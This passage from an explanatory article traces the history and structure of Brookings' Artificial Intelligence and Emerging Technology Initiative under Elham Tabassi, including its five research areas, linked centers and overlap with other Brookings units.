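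On July 25, 2024, the two of them published *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance?* Longterm Wiki's copy of the article lists their AIET titles in the byline. They found "surprising overlap" between the Trump and Biden administrations. For example, both had restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China and joined international efforts to set norms for AI.

Biden and Trump differed mainly over risk. In October 2023 Biden had ordered developers of advanced AI systems to share safety test results with the government, and Trump had promised to rescind the order "on day one". Wirtschafter and Belle thought AI policy was especially vulnerable to a change of president because it rested on executive power. They counted 298 bills relevant to AI since 2017, 183 introduced after the launch of ChatGPT, but Congress had not passed a comprehensive law. Trump rescinded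 the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

They were more doubtful about diplomacy, and found it "hard to imagine" official talks with China continuing uninterrupted under Trump. In November 2026 Brookings advertised an online event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, on how the two governments were moving forward with a formal dialogue and an emergency communication channel. The talks had therefore either continued after Trump's return or stopped and later resumed.

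The initiative's page also carried work by people outside its staff. In October 2024, Brookings listed a piece by Joshua Meltzer of Global Economy and Development with Paul Triolo, and another by Molly Kinder, Xavier de Souza Briggs, Mark Muro and Sifan Liu. Muro was a Metro scholar, so the page covered more of the institution than the 2019 workstreams had, even though the initiative had no known director. The reason may only be that Brookings had begun posting the programs' AI research there. Wirtschafter contributed another piece in January 2025.

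### Tabassi's appointment

Two weeks later, on January 30, 2025, Brookings announced that Elham Tabassi would become director on March 10. She came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. She joined NIST as a bench scientist in 1999, according to Brookings' *Elham Tabassi*, and worked on fingerprints and other biometrics. An algorithm she invented to judge the quality of fingerprint images became a global standard. She later became associate director for emerging technologies in NIST's information technology laboratory, and then the agency's chief AI advisor.

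Tabassi is best known as the lead author of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency published in January 2023. It is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, and it divides their work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who in the organization is responsible for AI risks and what its policies are.
- **Map:** work out where a system will operate and whom it could affect.
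- **Measure:** test the system and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to act on, and how.

The framework lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. Both a bank and a hospital can therefore use it, which probably helped it spread. But a company can follow the framework and still release a system that other people would consider too dangerous.

Tabassi's background was very different from those of the earlier leaders. Allen was a general, and Meserole was a scholar of politics and religion. Tabassi has two degrees in electrical engineering and spent more than 25 years in the civil service. She was also the first federal coordinator for AI standards, which was useful preparation for the initiative because she had to coordinate agencies she did not run.

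Brookings called the initiative "institution-wide," but Tabassi, like Meserole, also has a post in one program. She is a senior fellow in Global Economy and Development, which had no named role in the 2019 plan. Brookings did not explain the choice of program, but it may reflect her international work, which included serving as vice chair of the OECD's working party on AI governance.

Tabassi still appears to be the director, and there is no sign of a successor. Her current Brookings biography and Lawfare's page on her both list her as director, and she opened an event in that role on April 15, 2026.

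### Five areas of focus

By November 2026 Brookings had rewritten the initiative's page. Brookings now gives it three jobs: original research, meetings, and collaboration among research centers. The research falls into five areas:

- standards and other approaches that make the governance of AI more transparent and accountable;
- ways to measure and guide AI's effects on the economy and labor markets;
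- principles that help AI contribute to human development and make it more trustworthy;
- compatible rules that let countries cooperate across borders;
- early study of other emerging technologies, and of how to evaluate and govern them.

Tabassi's influence is easy to see here. Brookings complains of a lack of standardized methods for testing and monitoring AI systems, and argues that "we cannot govern what we cannot measure". This is reasonable for the kind of standards that NIST writes, since a safety standard is hard to apply if nobody agrees on how to test for it. It is too strong as a general claim, because a government can ban a use of AI, or make a company pay for the harm it causes, without measuring the system very precisely.

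The five new areas are broader than the 2019 workstreams. Economics and human development now have their own areas, while bias and national security do not, though both could fit within the broader headings. Brookings named a scholar to lead each workstream in 2019 but does not name anyone to lead the five areas, so it is harder to tell who is responsible for each area's output.

At least one of the areas, economic transformation from AI, is active. Brookings lists three items on it from the spring of 2026. The earliest is a March 11 conversation with Senator Mark Kelly about AI, workers and national security.

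In April, Tabassi opened an event on what policymakers can learn from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual collection of data about AI. The transcript, Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026), shows that Sha Sajadieh, who leads the Index, presented the report. Ray Perrault, a co-chair of the Index's steering committee, on which Tabassi also serves, then joined a conversation about economic and workforce data. The event fits Tabassi's interest in measurement and shows that she also brought a network of outside experts to Brookings.

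The third is a May 5 paper, "AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness". Its authors include Tabassi, Belle and Cameron Kerry, a visiting fellow who had led another Brookings project, the Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence, with Meltzer. The paper is better evidence of collaboration than a list of centers, because people from the initiative and from another project wrote it together.

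Wirtschafter also has a 2026 report, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. According to the Digital Government Hub's summary, it draws on several years of agencies' lists of their AI uses, federal employment records, and interviews with agency technologists. It spans three presidential administrations and looks at why some agencies have adopted AI faster than others. Since she holds a joint post, it is unclear whether the report belongs to the initiative, Foreign Policy or both.

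### Seven centers

Brookings names seven centers whose work the initiative is supposed to connect:

| Program | Centers named |
| --- | --- |
| Global Economy and Development | Center for Universal Education; Center for Sustainable Development; Africa Growth Initiative |
| Foreign Policy | Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology; John L. Thornton China Center |
| Governance Studies | Center for Technology Innovation |
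| Economic Studies | Center on Regulation and Markets |
| Brookings Metro | None |

Tabassi's own program has the most of the seven on the list. Metro's absence is odd, because Muro's work on AI is among the most widely reported at Brookings. In July 2025 he co-authored a report on how ready American regions were to benefit from AI. More than 30 articles cited it, including a front-page story in the Los Angeles Times, according to Brookings' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Brookings says the seven represent "a broader network", so Metro's absence from the list does not mean it is excluded from the network.

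The centers already existed and did not need the initiative to study AI. The Center on Regulation and Markets, for example, held a webinar in September 2023 on regulating the most capable models. Its director, Sanjay Patnaik, introduced the webinar, and the head of Economic Studies opened it (transcript, Brookings, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023). The guests included Representative Ted Lieu and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Allen's special fund had supported AI work by Patnaik and other scholars in 2020, so the early money may have had a lasting effect outside the initiative.

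This continued after the relaunch. The Center for Universal Education announced a symposium on AI and young children, in its own name, for September 9, 2026. Brookings' *Generation AI starts early symposium* presents the center and Zero to Three, an early childhood organization, as the hosts.

Brookings writes that the initiative "strengthens connections among these centers", but it does not mention a shared calendar, joint funding or regular meetings of the seven directors, any of which would support the claim. The May 2026 paper is the clearest sign so far that the connections produce research.

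### TechPolicy bridge and the AI capability hub

Brookings says the initiative's TechPolicy bridge brings together people from technology, government, civil society and universities who may not otherwise meet. Meserole had a similar aim for TechStream but pursued it mainly by publishing articles.

Brookings describes TechPolicy bridge in the present tense, which suggests it has started. It also says its research is "informing decisions in boardrooms and capitals worldwide", but it does not name any of those decisions or any meeting held under the TechPolicy bridge name. The AI Index event brought technical experts to a policy audience, but the transcript's title page presents it simply as a Brookings event.

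The AI capability hub is still a plan, and Brookings describes nearly all of it in the future tense. The hub would give scholars AI tools and better access to data, and a new group of technical analysts and data scientists would be among those using AI in research. Brookings hopes that scholars who use AI in their own work will give better advice about it, and it wants to share what it learns with other institutions.

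Brookings's leaders supported the plan. In the 2025 annual report, the board's co-chairs wrote that Brookings intends to use AI to speed up research and deepen analysis. President Cecilia Rouse wrote that Brookings was already using new technologies, including AI, to study where its work has an impact. That is a management use of AI and does not show that the hub had opened.

If Brookings builds the hub, it could matter more to the initiative than another research area would. Many scholars in the programs might come to the director for a data scientist or a tool that sorts thousands of documents, which would give them a practical reason to cooperate. But the initiative could become mostly a technical support office. Helping an economist analyze job postings is useful, but it does not by itself produce research on how to govern AI.

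### CTI and the Strobe Talbott Center

There is no sign that Brookings has merged the initiative into another unit. The initiative has its own entry on Brookings' *Research Programs* page, and Brookings still features it separately on its *Technology & Information* page. The latter page carries the initiative's old description, so Brookings has not finished updating its website, but it does not place the initiative under a center.

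The stronger case for absorption is that other units now do work that the initiative used to do, or could do. The overlap is greatest with two centers:

| | AIET Initiative | CTI | Strobe Talbott Center |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Institution-wide | Governance Studies | Foreign Policy |
| Director | Elham Tabassi | Nicol Turner Lee | Michael O'Hanlon |
| Subjects | AI and other emerging technologies, in five areas | Technology policy | Security, strategy and technology |
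| Typical work | Joint papers, events, connecting centers | TechTank podcast, AI Equity Lab | Knight Forum on Geopolitics |

CTI publishes more regularly than the initiative. Turner Lee and Darrell West moderate CTI's podcast, TechTank, which comes out every two weeks, according to Brookings' *What a Trump presidency means for tech*. It was still running in November 2026, when Turner Lee interviewed Vilas Dhar about inclusive AI and how to fund it in *Who decides the future of AI?*. The initiative has had no comparable series since TechStream stopped.

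CTI also launched the AI Equity Lab in 2023, a research project on making AI more inclusive. The lab had involved more than 60 experts by December 2024, according to *Why an equity lens is critical in the design and deployment of AI* (2024). Turner Lee had led the initiative's AI and Bias workstream from the same center. The lab looks like that workstream's successor in subject and leadership, although Brookings does not describe it that way. If so, CTI took over one part of the initiative while the rest continued.

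The Strobe Talbott Center's work is closer to national security, Meserole's old subject, and Brandt belonged to both the center and the initiative. In October 2024 O'Hanlon hosted the Knight Forum on Geopolitics, which covered the dangers of AI and disinformation as well as wars, climate change and food insecurity. The speakers included Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, and Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. AI is only one of the center's concerns, so a merger would leave no obvious place for much of the initiative's economic and development work.

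Brookings also credits AI research to other people. It praises Kinder's findings on how AI could affect white-collar and early-career jobs in the economy chapter of its 2025 annual report. In the chapter on government reform, it says that Kerry and Meltzer sent the Trump administration recommendations for its AI Action Plan, and that White House memos on buying AI "reflected" them. This does not show that officials got the ideas from Brookings.

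Some overlap is probably useful, because scholars can disagree and a donor or reader interested in schools can go straight to the people who study schools. But outsiders may struggle to tell who speaks for which part of the work. Brookings writes that the initiative "drives" its work on AI, but sends readers to a different page for the full list of AI projects, events and scholars.

### The existential risk discussion of September 2026

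In September 2026 Brookings published *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, in which "scholars from across Brookings" discuss the risks of AI and what regulation could do about them. This seems like an ideal task for the initiative, because the subject needs several kinds of expertise and the initiative's director wrote the government's best-known guide to AI risk.

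Governance Studies probably organized the discussion, however. Brookings lists that program's media office as the contact. This is weaker evidence than a credit, since a press office can handle work from elsewhere, but Brookings lists the same office for TechTank, which does come from Governance Studies. Neither the title nor Brookings' summary of the discussion mentions the AIET Initiative, though its staff may still have taken part.

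CTI was working on the same question that week. In the TechTank episode *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*, whose transcript is dated September 21, West discussed AI safety proposals with Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Galston of Governance Studies. West had once led the initiative's work on AI governance and was now covering the subject for CTI.

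*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, a Brookings article from around June 2026, fits the same pattern. It deals with the growing and inconsistent body of AI rules around the world. Reducing that fragmentation is part of the initiative's fourth area of focus, but the article's contact is again the Governance Studies media office.

The likely explanation is that Governance Studies could organize a discussion while the subject was in the news and invite people from other programs without going through the initiative. It had scholars who already worked on regulation, a regular podcast and its own media office.
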